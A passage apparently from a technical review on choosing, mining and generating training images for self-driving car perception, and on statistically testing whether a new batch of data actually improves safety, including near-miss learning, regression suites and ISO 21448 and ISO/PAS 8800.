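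Choosing clips by uncertainty, measured as entropy, made the model worse. Adding 2,000 of these clips tripled the training set but lowered the overall score from 72.00 to 69.94 and the collision score from 94.05 to 93.14. One possible reason is that the model chooses among 16,384 candidate paths, and in an open car park many of them are equally good. Such a scene has high entropy even if the model has nothing to learn from it, and by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument, its arbitrary label adds noise.

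#### Which clips come first

Dimlioglu and colleagues rank the clips within a cluster by the current model's driving score, but they contradict themselves about whether high or low scores come first. Their description of the method puts the highest-scoring clips first. Their test of the ranking without clusters adds the lowest-scoring clips first, and their discussion of the results also refers to low scores.

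The order in which clips are added matters for safety. Starting with the lowest scores adds scenes in which the car collides or leaves the road, while starting with the highest adds scenes it already handles well. The lowest-first version is more plausible, because ranking alone accounted for most of the gain up to about 800 clips, and easy scenes probably wouldn't have helped that much. Anyone who uses the method should try both orders.

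The ranking also needs labels, since the driving score depends on where the other road users are. Dimlioglu and colleagues tested three less demanding substitutes (the model's training loss, the size of its gradient and the sensitivity of its output), but none gave a similar ranking. For unlabelled images, a team would have to rely on automatic labels or choose clips at random within each cluster. In the tests, the second option still did much better than choosing at random from the whole pool.

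### What a safety-only target would select

MOSAIC's driving score penalizes leaving the drivable area as heavily as causing a serious collision. Leaving the road can be deadly, but it may also just put a wheel on an empty verge. A team that cares about harm would weight the two differently and might then choose different images.

Suppose pilot runs with equal numbers of clips from two clusters give the following gains, starting from the model in the table above.

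| Cluster | Gain, drivable area | Gain, collisions | Gain in the product of the two | Harm avoided, collision = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding suburban roads | 4.0 | 0.2 | 5.0% | 4.0 + 10 × 0.2 = 6 |
| Busy crossings | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 1.0 + 10 × 1.0 = 11 |

By the mixed score, the suburban road images are worth more than twice as much as the crossing images. The crossing images become more valuable once a collision is more than 3.75 times as harmful as leaving the road, and are worth nearly twice as much as the suburban ones if it is ten times as harmful. The pilot runs already provide all nine scores, so a team can compare several harm weights without extra training.

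The main drawback is noise. In the first experiment, the 250 clips that MOSAIC chose raised the whole score by 5.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across repeated runs, and the collision score by 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.74. A team would need about seven pilot runs for the collision gain to be three times its standard error, while one run is enough for the whole score. A continuous measure, such as the smallest distance to another road user, might need fewer runs than a count of collisions.

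A target based only on collisions would also reward a car for hardly moving. In the second experiment, some of MOSAIC's advantage on collisions may come from slower driving. With 400 clips from MOSAIC, the collision score rose from 95.30 to 97.75, but the progress score fell from 88.09 to 87.62. With 400 random clips, the collision score rose to 96.71 and the progress score rose to 88.75. A safety target should include the harm from needless braking, and the team should compare batches at the same level of progress.

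Even with the right target, the method can't forecast the value of the rarest scenes. A pilot run of 400 clips needs a cluster with at least 400 clips. If the pool contains only 30 clips of children running out from between parked cars, they will end up in a larger cluster of ordinary street scenes, and that cluster's curve will be almost useless for estimating their value.

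## Collecting rare scenes and near misses

If a candidate pool holds only 30 clips of children running out from between parked cars, a team needs more such clips before it can estimate how much they help. Ordinary driving yields them slowly. Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of recordings for unusual scenes and kept about 0.03%, so collecting an hour of such scenes takes roughly 3,000 hours of driving. A team can search its vehicles' existing recordings, learn from near misses (which are far more common than crashes), or generate the scenes it lacks.

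### Searching recorded driving

A fleet records far more video than it can send back, so developers use triggers, rules that make a vehicle save the last few seconds. Hard braking is an obvious trigger because it often follows a late detection. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes just hard enough to stop before a pedestrian, after a delay of 0.4 seconds. It must brake at 1.8 m/s² if it detects her 60 metres away, and at 5.0 m/s² if it detects her 25 metres away. A trigger set at 4 m/s² therefore saves the clip only if the car first detects her within 30 metres.

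But a self-driving car that never detects the pedestrian doesn't brake. If she jumps back in time, the trigger saves nothing, and the team loses the clip with the worst perception error. A person's reaction can serve as the trigger instead. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses disengagements, when a person takes over from a self-driving bus, to trigger further training of the bus's planner. A car with a human driver can also run a perception system in the background and save a clip whenever the driver brakes hard for something the system hasn't detected.

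Waymo's search used rules and a vision-language model. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe the resulting public dataset of 4,021 clips, sorted into 11 groups such as construction zones, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. One clip shows a flock of birds on the road and another a falling scooter. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and people then threw out 70% of those. (The clips last 20 seconds each, which makes about 22 hours in total, although the paper gives 12.)

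The 0.03% is the share of driving that passed both filters, and the true share of unusual scenes may well be higher. The search rules rely on automatic labels, so they can miss a scene when the labelling system doesn't detect the object that makes it unusual. The reviewers couldn't correct this because they saw only what the search had kept. To find out how much the search misses, Waymo would have to review a random sample of the rejected miles. At a true share of 0.03%, 10,000 random miles would contain about three unusual ones, so this check would require a lot of reviewing.

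#### Searching by words or example images

Retrieval lets a team search its stored images for something its labels don't cover, such as a person on crutches. The query can be a phrase or a few example images. A network turns the query and each image into lists of numbers that can be compared, and a program then ranks the images by how closely their lists match the query's.

To measure how well this works, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAD*, had people check 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets for 90 rare classes of object and scene. This took more than a minute per image and over 7,000 hours in total. Thirty of the classes appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images in the training and validation sets.

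The table shows mean average precision, which here scores a ranked list of images rather than detected boxes. It is 100% if every relevant image ranks above every irrelevant one.

| Search method | Text query | Query of five images |
|---|---|---|
| RADIO, one list of numbers per image | 9.49% | 4.34% |
| NARADIO, one list per patch of the image | 14.27% | 8.31% |
| BLIP2 | 9.14% | 7.95% |
| BLIP2 after training on the 90 classes | 12.06% | 11.13% |

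NARADIO, the best method without extra training, ranks an image by its best-matching patch, so it can find a small object in a street scene. For conditions that fill the image, such as fog or snow, the single list did better with text queries (22% against 15%). Text queries worked better than example images for all but one of the methods tested, perhaps because five photographs of people on crutches also resemble many photographs of pavements.

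Embacher and colleagues call these results unsatisfactory, but the results could still save a lot of work. If a class has K relevant images, NARADIO's first K results contain 18% of them, on average across classes. At that rate, checking the first 250 results for a class with 250 relevant images among 345,000 would find 45 of them, while finding 45 by random checking would take about 62,000 images. Results for the rarest classes may be worse than average.

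Which 45 images the search finds matters more for safety. They are probably the ones where the object is large and clear, which are the least useful for training a detector. Embacher and colleagues say that small and distant objects are particularly hard to retrieve, and their test excludes images in which the relevant object covers fewer than 50 pixels. BLIP2's extra training used the same 90 classes as the test, so its gain may not extend to a class that nobody has labelled. The study also measured only whether a search finds the images, not whether training a detector on them makes it safer.

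### Learning from near misses

University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that training on near misses together with crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. The team tested the vehicle at Mcity, the university's test track, and published the study in Nature Communications. A shorter account from the university's transportation research institute (UMTRI), also titled *Self-driving cars*, adds that the method generates the near misses in simulation and prioritizes them in training.

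Neither account explains what the 90% measures or which system it is compared with, and a caption in the first gives the figure as "up to 90%". The choice of comparison could greatly change what the figure means. Suppose a car crashes in 100 test scenes after ordinary training, in 20 after training on crashes as well, and in 10 after training on both crashes and near misses. The last version has 90% fewer crashes than the first but only 50% fewer than the second, and only the 50% reduction would be due to the near misses.

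A Michigan traffic laboratory released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), which probably belongs to the same study. Its title suggests a method like the group's earlier one for safety tests. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues drop the uneventful moments from the data and keep the critical ones.

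The Michigan study trains the algorithms that control how the vehicle moves, not a network that recognises objects in images, so the 90% doesn't measure how much near-miss images would help a detector. They could still help one. If a car detects a pedestrian late but stops in time, the recording includes the images in which the detector missed her, followed by images in which she is plainly visible. Annotators can trace her back from the later images and label the earlier ones correctly.

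#### Why near misses carry information

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes the problem that near misses are meant to ease, which is that dangerous events are rare and differ from one another in many ways. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain or darkness, make 1,024 combinations. If one scene in 10,000 is dangerous, it would take about 10 million scenes to get one dangerous example of each combination, even if they were all equally common.

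Near misses provide many more examples than crashes do. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and the transportation research institute, estimates that they are a thousand times as common in simulated tests. Suppose a system has 10 crashes and 10,000 near misses in a long simulation, then 9 crashes and 9,000 near misses in the same simulation after retraining. If the events are independent, the random error in a count of N is about √N, which is 32% of the original 10 crashes but only 1% of the original 10,000 near misses. The drop in crashes could easily be chance, while the drop in near misses is about seven times its standard error. If a fixed share of near misses turn into crashes, the team can conclude that the crash rate also fell by about 10%.

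Near misses also help with training. A score based on distance distinguishes a car that passes a cyclist by 10 centimetres from one that passes by 2 metres, which a crash count doesn't, so a network can improve before it ever crashes. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator in which the other vehicles learn to cause near misses while the self-driving car learns to cope with them. The reward depends on how close the encounter was, whether or not it ended in a collision.

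A near miss also shows that a crash was avoidable. Some crashes are unavoidable by the time the scene begins, so a system can't learn to avoid them. Corso and colleagues similarly gave no weight to images taken too late for the aircraft to climb. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tested this idea with driving models in simulation. Models trained on replayed recordings crashed in 18.7% of scenes. The rate was 16.0% for models trained on scenes generated to be dangerous, and 14.8% when the generated scenes also left a way to avoid crashing. The last two rates are too close to tell apart, given a spread of 1.3 to 2.6 points between runs. However, models trained on the avoidable scenes took 27% fewer steps to bring the crash rate below 16%.

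#### Near misses and crashes with different causes

The argument from counts fails if near misses and crashes have different causes. An invented breakdown of the 10 crashes and 10,000 near misses shows how.

| Cause | Near misses before | Near misses after | Crashes before | Crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 9,900 | 4,950 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The car doesn't detect a pedestrian | 100 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
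| Total | 10,000 | 5,150 | 10 | 12.5 |

The team has halved the danger from cars that cut in and doubled the danger from undetected pedestrians. Near misses fall by almost half, but the expected number of crashes rises by a quarter.

Perception errors could plausibly produce such a pattern. When a car detects someone late, it can still brake or swerve, which often turns a crash into a near miss. When it doesn't detect them at all, only that person can prevent the crash, so missed detections should cause fewer near misses per crash than late ones. A team that trains mainly on near misses would see too few missed detections, the errors it most needs to fix.

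Counting near misses separately for each cause solves much of this problem if the team knows how often each kind ends in a crash. A realistic simulator could supply those ratios. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes one that produces 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km at a roundabout where the real rate is 1.21, and its mix of crash types and severities is also close to the real one. But it models how vehicles behave in traffic, so it can't be used to estimate how often a camera system's missed detections end in a crash.

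### Generating the missing scenes

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues generate pictures until they find some that a detector gets wrong, then train the detector on those. Their generator pastes one to three cars onto a photograph of a road. It has 35 roads, 36 car models and 14 settings, including the cars' positions and the picture's brightness and contrast. Because the generator places the cars, it can label each one with the correct bounding box. A picture is a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 75%.

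The detector was first trained on 1,500 random pictures and reached 98% precision and recall on 750 others, but the search still found many counterexamples. The table shows the detector's results on a mixed set of these counterexamples after retraining, averaged over five experiments.

| Pictures added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of old pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
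| 750 counterexamples, settings drawn at random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, settings spread evenly | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 250 counterexamples, settings guided by earlier errors | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Counterexamples clearly beat altered copies, but the altered copies contain no new scenes. A comparison with 750 new pictures chosen at random is missing, and it would show how much of the gain comes from choosing pictures the detector got wrong and how much from simply adding new ones.

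The method in the last row is the most useful for a team with a small budget, because it achieved nearly the same result with a third of the images. In this method, Dreossi and colleagues recorded the settings of every counterexample in a table and looked for patterns, much as SEDE later did with rules. A search guided by the patterns found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for a random search.

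Patterns in the counterexamples need careful interpretation. A forest road with a white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times in 500 counterexamples, and Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the detector doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads. To support that, they would need to know how often the generator produces such pictures and how often the detector gets them right. They also contradict themselves about their statistical analysis, first saying that a high value means a setting hardly matters and then that it means the detector is sensitive to that setting. A more reliable method is to vary one setting at a time and measure the error rate. *VERIFAI* (2019), a testing toolkit that includes Dreossi and colleagues' procedure, lets engineers search for either varied counterexamples or many similar ones.

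#### From generated pictures to real ones

Dreossi and colleagues tested only on generated images, and they note that real images would probably require methods for adapting a network from generated images to real ones. SEDE's gains on real photographs are some evidence that rendered images can help with real ones, but those photographs showed faces, which are much simpler than street scenes.

Generated images can also introduce a false cue, as the hospitals did in the X-ray study by Compton and colleagues. If a team renders only scenes in which a child runs into the road, the network can learn to predict a child wherever the renderer's style appears, which doesn't help it detect children in real driving. Also rendering the same streets without the child removes this cue, and pairs of images that differ only in the child would teach the network to use the right part of the picture. The pasted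 cars in the 2018 study may have had a similar flaw, because a detector could learn to find the pasted edges.

A fair test would train one system on a set of real images plus generated scenes, and another on the same set plus an equal number of new real images, then compare how often each misses real critical objects. An improvement over the original set wouldn't justify the generated scenes if ordinary recordings would have helped as much.

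### Rare scenes or the real mix

All of these methods produce a training set that misrepresents how common things are on the road. Embacher and colleagues found that objects in CODA, a public set of preselected unusual scenes, are often about ten times as frequent as rare objects in unfiltered driving. The alternative is to give each kind of scene the same share of the training set as it has on the road.

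Keeping rare scenes as common in the training set as they are on the road keeps the network's probabilities correct. Suppose an animal stands on the road in 0.1% of real images but in 10% of the training images. The network's odds for an animal are then 111 times too high. A shadow that should get a 1% probability of being an animal gets 53%, and the car may brake for it.

But a matched set contains very few unusual scenes. If 0.03% of driving is unusual, a million matched images include about 300 unusual ones, spread over many kinds of scene. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a rare case's share of the training examples may determine how quickly a network learns it, so matching could leave the network unable to handle rare cases, which is the skill it needs most.

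A team can train on many rare scenes and then correct for the real mix by dividing the network's odds of an animal by 111, which brings the shadow back to 1%. The correction is exact only if the collected animals look like the ones on the road. If the search found mostly large animals in daylight, the network may still be wrong about small ones at night, so the team should set its confidence thresholds using recordings with the real mix.

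Tests can use the same principle. If a simulator makes cars cut in 100 times as often as they do in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as one hundredth of a crash. This gives the right average crash rate with much less driving. University of Michigan Engineering says the Michigan group's earlier work cut the miles needed for testing by 99.9%. Feng and colleagues claim that dropping the uneventful moments doesn't bias the result.

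The training set should also include some randomly chosen recordings, because engineers can search only for scenes they have thought of. A hard-braking trigger can catch some others, since a driver may brake for something no engineer has imagined. But neither method will find the ordinary shadows and signs that cause mild false braking, and a detector trained on too few of them may make the car brake more often in everyday traffic.

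### The seesaw problem

After engineers find a failure and train the system on simulated variations of it, another side of the same failure or a new one often appears later. Liu calls this the "seesaw problem." In his view, a team can either redesign the network, which takes too much time and money, or change the training data. The university presents the mixture of crashes and near misses as better training data, but neither of its accounts includes a measurement of whether old failures return less often.

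Dreossi and colleagues report some numbers, although their detector is old and their pictures are artificial. They repeated their procedure three times, each time finding new counterexamples for the best detector so far and adding some of them to the training set. The table shows that detector's precision on ordinary test pictures and on each set of counterexamples.

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | First counterexamples | Second counterexamples | Third counterexamples |
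|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5% | 69.6% | – | – |
| After one round | 98.8% | 82.0% | 59.2% | – |
| After two rounds | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 53.1% |
| After three rounds | 99.7% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% |

In the third round, precision on the new counterexamples rose by 35 points, while precision fell by 2.7 points on the first set and 1.2 on the second. Recall on both older sets fell too. A team that tested only on ordinary pictures would have missed these small losses, because precision there reached its highest value. With more counterexamples in the third round, precision on the first set fell to between 73% and 75%, but adding fewer also made it worse.

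The low scores on each new set (59.2% and 53.1%) may reflect new failures caused by the repair or old ones that the previous search hadn't found. The scores would be low in either case, because the procedure picks pictures that the current detector gets wrong. To find out which, Dreossi and colleagues would have to run the earlier detectors on the later counterexamples, which would fill the empty cells in the table. If the original detector also failed on those pictures, the repair didn't cause the failures.

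If the failure existed before the repair, a wider search would have found it sooner. If the repair caused it, the team can keep more of the old examples in training, add fewer new ones, or use a larger network, as with any dilution of rare scenes. New counterexamples became harder to find with each round. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat this as informal evidence that the detector was improving, but the searches covered only scenes that 35 backgrounds and 36 cars can produce.

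Retraining a network to fix some failures can make others worse. A team can guard against this by keeping every old failure as a permanent test, weighting each by the harm it could cause, and rejecting a retrained network if its weighted total of failures rises.

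## Testing whether a batch of images added safety

If a retrained network detects pedestrians it used to miss, the new images may not be the reason. Training starts from random parameters and uses the images in random order, so two networks trained on the same images miss partly different sets of people. Suppose each misses 20 of 200 critical pedestrians, including 12 that both miss. A team that retests only the first network's failures will find that the second network detects 8 of them, even though no images were added. The team won't notice the 8 other pedestrians that only the second network misses.

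A fairer test has seven steps:

1. Before training, write down which pedestrians count as critical, which result will decide the matter, and how much needless braking is acceptable.
2. Set aside test scenes that played no part in choosing images, recorded in other places and on other days than the training images.
3. Train on the old images alone, on the old images plus a random batch, and on the old images plus the selected batch. Use the same number of training steps and at least five random seeds for each.
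4. Set each network's confidence threshold so that all of them cause needless braking equally often.
5. Count the critical misses in the test scenes, and weight them by how often each kind of scene occurs on the road.
6. Let the networks drive through the same simulated scenes with the vehicle's own controller, then repeat some of the scenes on a test track.
7. Rerun the scenes that the old system handled safely.

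### Three training sets

The table shows invented results for the 200 critical pedestrians, with five training runs per set.

| Training set | Critical misses in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Old images | 20, 22, 19, 21, 18 | 20 |
| Old images + random batch | 14, 17, 13, 16, 15 | 15 |
| Old images + selected batch | 10, 12, 9, 13, 11 | 11 |

The selected batch prevents nine misses on average, but a random batch of the same size prevents five, so selection accounts for only four of the nine. A t-test on the two sets of five runs gives p ≈ 0.004 for that difference. With a single run of each, the team might have seen 13 misses with each batch and concluded that selection was useless.

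Both batches should come from the same pool and go to the same annotators, and the team should draw a new random batch for each run, in case one is unusually good. Batches with the same number of images can still differ in content. If each selected image shows 12 pedestrians and each random one shows 3, a second random batch with as many labelled pedestrians as the selected batch would show whether the extra labels explain the gain.

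Both networks must also train for the same number of steps. If the team fixes the number of passes through the data, the network trained on only the old images takes fewer steps and may do worse for that reason alone.

These repeats are expensive. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* that training one detector on a large driving dataset took up to 282 hours on a graphics processor. Fifteen runs of that length would take 4,230 hours and cost about $10,500 at the hourly price they assume. A carmaker can afford that for an important batch, but a university group comparing ten selection methods probably can't.

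### Equal rates of needless braking

New images can make a network more confident about everything, which has the same effect as lowering its threshold. Another invented example shows how to detect this.

| Network | Threshold | Critical misses | Needless braking per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 20 | 1 |
| New | 0.50 | 10 | 2 |
| New | 0.60 | 18 | 1 |
| Old | 0.40 | 11 | 2 |

The batch added very little safety. At equal rates of needless braking, the new network misses 18 pedestrians where the old one missed 20, or 10 instead of 11 at a different rate. Critical misses seem to halve when both networks use a threshold of 0.50, but that comparison doesn't hold the rate of needless braking equal.

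The team should set the thresholds on separate recordings with the ordinary mix of roads, including empty roads. It should also count only the false positives that make the controller brake.

### Repaired misses and new ones

Suppose that, after this adjustment, one network trained on the old images misses 20 of the 200 critical pedestrians and one trained with the selected batch misses 10. The second network repairs 14 misses and causes 4 new ones. The other 182 pedestrians can't show which network is better, because both networks detect them or both miss them. If the networks were equally good, each of the 18 changes would be as likely to be a repair as a new miss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

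p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2^18 ≈ 0.03

Each number in brackets is how many ways there are to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 18 changes. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A test that ignores the pairing and compares 20 misses in 200 with 10 in 200 gives p ≈ 0.09.

The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many pedestrians changed.

| Misses repaired | New misses | Net gain | p |
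|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 19 | 9 | 10 | 0.09 |

Two hundred critical pedestrians are too few to detect small gains. A batch with half the effect would repair 7 misses and add 2 new ones, which gives p = 0.18. The team would need about 400 critical pedestrians to bring p down to 0.03.

The paired test compares only two trained networks, so its result may come from a lucky training run. The t-test covers several runs but tests every run on the same 200 pedestrians, so its result may depend on which pedestrians were chosen. To estimate how much the gain would vary with new runs and new pedestrians, a team can resample both the training runs and the test recordings a few thousand times, drawing at random with repeats allowed and recalculating the gain each time.

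#### No misses at all

If a network detects every pedestrian in n independent cases, the highest miss rate m that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

With 300 cases and no misses, the upper bound m on the miss rate is 1%. One miss raises the bound to 1.6%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 km, a 1% miss rate means one miss every 100,000 km on average.

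Road driving alone can't test a batch of images. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. By the same rule, a car would have to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it does no worse, and strictly it would have to start again after every retraining.

### Frames from one recording

The bound of 1% assumes 300 independent cases. Three hundred frames from ten recordings are far from that, because a network that detects a pedestrian in one frame will probably detect her in the next, when she has hardly moved. If there are k frames per recording and the results within a recording have a correlation of ρ, then roughly

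independent cases = frames / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 30 frames per recording and ρ = 0.8, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 12 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 22% instead of 1%. The paired test has the same weakness, since all 14 repaired misses could be frames of one man with an umbrella. It's safer to count each encounter once and score it as a miss if the car detects the pedestrian too late to stop. This also avoids counting brief gaps in detection that a tracker would bridge.

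Frames from one recording do more damage when they are split between the training and test sets, because the network can then do well by remembering the scene. Abrecht and colleagues warn that recordings from the same part of a city can cause this problem even if no two frames match, and they note that Cityscapes puts each city entirely in one set. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test recordings were often made in the same places. When the researchers separated the recordings by location, the scores of networks that draw road maps fell sharply.

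Software that searches for near-identical images can catch copied frames, but it may miss the same crossing filmed a week later in the rain. To catch that kind of repeat, a team needs to know where each recording was made.

### Weighting rare scenes

Including many rare scenes in a test set makes the results for those scenes more precise but distorts the overall result. Suppose half of the 200 critical pedestrians are in ordinary daylight and half in rain at night, while on the road 95% of such encounters happen in daylight.

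| Scene | Share of encounters on the road | Misses among 100, old network | Misses among 100, new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 5 | 7 |
| Rain at night | 5% | 15 | 3 |

The new network misses half as many pedestrians in the test set, 10 instead of 20. On the road, though, the expected miss rate rises from 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15% = 5.5% to 0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 3% = 6.8%. The batch has therefore made the car less safe, unless misses in the rain cause far more harm than misses in daylight.

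This conclusion is also uncertain. Each daylight pedestrian now counts 19 times as much as one in the rain, so the result depends on two extra misses that could be due to chance. The team needs to test on more daylight pedestrians before it accepts or rejects the batch.

Feng and colleagues used such weights in simulated tests of a self-driving car on a two-lane highway. They made the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously at selected moments, which raised the crash rate from 1.58 in 10 million tests to 3.21 in 1,000. They then weighted each crash by its likelihood in normal traffic divided by its likelihood in the test. The weighted crash rate matched the rate in normal simulated traffic, within the precision of the tests. Estimating the rate with an error of about 30% took 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in normal simulated traffic.

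A team testing a detector would need such ratios not only for traffic but also for light, weather and the appearance of pedestrians, which are harder to obtain. If the team has guessed the share of rainy nights, it should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

### From fewer misses to fewer collisions

The closed-loop test is used to check whether fewer critical misses lead to fewer collisions, since they may not. Both networks should drive through the same scenes with the same traffic, so the team can apply the paired test to the scenes where only one crashes. The team should record impact speed, needless hard braking and progress separately.

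A simulator can give the wrong result even with the real controller. Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.4 seconds, so it needs 39 metres to stop. In the simulator, the detector first detects the pedestrian 45 metres away, and the car stops in time. On a test track, with real light and a real camera, it doesn't detect an identical dummy until 35 metres, and the car hits the dummy at 26 km/h.

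A simulator error that affects both networks equally may still leave them ranked correctly, but an error that favours one of them is more dangerous. If the selected batch was rendered in a simulator, the network trained on it has an unfair advantage when tested in that simulator, so the team should compare the networks in a different simulator or on real recordings. The team can also stage a few dozen scenes both in simulation and on a track, then check whether the gap between the two networks' detection distances is similar in both.

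Track tests can also leave out the detector. Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks while a simulator supplied the surrounding traffic. This makes it safe to stage near collisions, but virtual cars don't appear on camera, so such a test can't show whether new training images helped the car detect traffic.

### Checking for regressions

Abrecht and colleagues warn that tests may not reveal the side effects of adding data for under-represented cases. Permanent tests of old failures catch some of these side effects. A regression suite combines these tests with tests of ordinary driving that earlier versions handled safely.

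A new network that passes every scene in the test suite may still fail often on one type of scene. If it passes all 600 independent scenes, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.5%. But if the suite has 20 examples of each of 30 types of scene, the bound for any one type is 14%. The team should therefore include more examples of the types in which a failure would do the most harm. It should also run each simulated scene several times if the traffic varies between runs, because a system that crashes in one run out of ten will usually pass a single run.

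A small test suite can miss a real rise in failures, so a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that nothing got worse. The team should decide beforehand how large a rise in failures it can tolerate, and accept the new network only if the upper bound on the rise is below that limit.

### Test sets that wear out

Once a team has searched a test set for failures and collected similar images, a better score on that set is no longer evidence about other scenes. Even if nobody trains on the set, it still becomes less reliable, though more slowly, because information leaks from a hidden test set each time developers score a model on it, as Abrecht and colleagues point out. If a team tries 20 worthless batches and accepts any that reaches p < 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

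A team can limit the damage with three sets of scenes. It can search the first for failures as often as it likes, use the second to compare batches, and use the third only to decide whether to release the system. After a few releases, the team can move the third set into the regression suite and replace it with new recordings, which also capture changes such as new vehicles, different clothes or an ageing camera.

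The ranking of selection methods can depend heavily on the test set. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues trained detectors on images chosen by five methods and ranked the methods by mAP. Six of the ten pairs of methods ranked in opposite order on KITTI's validation images and on CODA, the set of unusual scenes. With training images from BDD100K, a larger driving dataset, eight of the ten pairs did. Some methods were nearly tied, so small changes were enough to swap them, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues caution that a 1% difference in mAP may mean little.

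One proposal is to choose the part of the validation set whose objects most resemble those in the target domain in shape, colour and texture. With BDD100K, the ranking on that part exactly matched the ranking on CODA. This could make a test more relevant, but it requires a sample of the target domain. For safety, that sample would have to contain dangerous encounters on real roads, and few teams have one.

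### What the safety standards ask for

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover this work in road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without a fault in the usual sense, because a system performs too poorly or its specification is inadequate. For example, a camera system might brake because it mistakes a road sign for a car. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for machine learning.

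Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion, which says how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which provides evidence that the system meets the criterion. For example, the criterion could be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics, and the target could be a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour (ISO, 2022). Developers can use the bound for zero misses to calculate the target from the criterion. If the criterion is one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, the car must drive about 30,000 hours without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion.

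The standard also separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and must monitor vehicles in use for new risks. A batch that fixes known failures provides evidence only about known scenarios. For unknown scenarios, a team needs scenes that it didn't choose for their difficulty, and reports from vehicles in use. The standard doesn't cover attacks, so a system can comply with it and still contain a fault that an attacker planted with poisoned images. A new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

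ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general minimum for data or accuracy. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Developers on each project have to argue, with evidence, that their AI is safe enough. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties for developers to consider under ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Developers first verify that the dataset meets its written requirements, then validate that it suits its purpose.

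Verification is the easier part, and a dataset can pass it without making anyone safer. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is at least 10,000 images with complete labels, so a set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. A set of 10,000 fully labelled images of empty motorways would pass. Another of their requirements excludes pedestrians more than 70% hidden, which may keep out unreliable labels but also removes the first images of a child stepping out from behind a van.

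The document's subclause on retraining also covers revalidation, re-approval and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues cite the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which here means test results for the old network don't automatically apply to the new one. ISO leaves much of the detail to each project, so the team has to justify its baseline, the number of training runs and the regressions it will tolerate.

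### Controls that published studies leave out

Most of the image-selection studies described here, including the one by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, compare the selected images with a random selection, but the study by Dreossi and colleagues does not. Fewer studies include a control retrained on the old images alone. The HUDD study had no such control, and it had no test images separate from those that guided the selection.

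Studies often use too few training runs. If a study trains three networks per method and all three from one method beat all three from the other, a rank test still gives p = 0.10. The aircraft study had three runs per method, and MOSAIC's larger experiment had two. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had four, the smallest number with which a rank test can reach p < 0.05.

Closed-loop tests are also uncommon. Fahmy et al., Dreossi et al. and Kassem Sbeyti et al. scored networks on images, without a controller. The aircraft study included closed-loop tests but no check for false alarms in an empty sky. Regression checks are rarer still, though Dreossi et al. retested earlier failures after each round of training.
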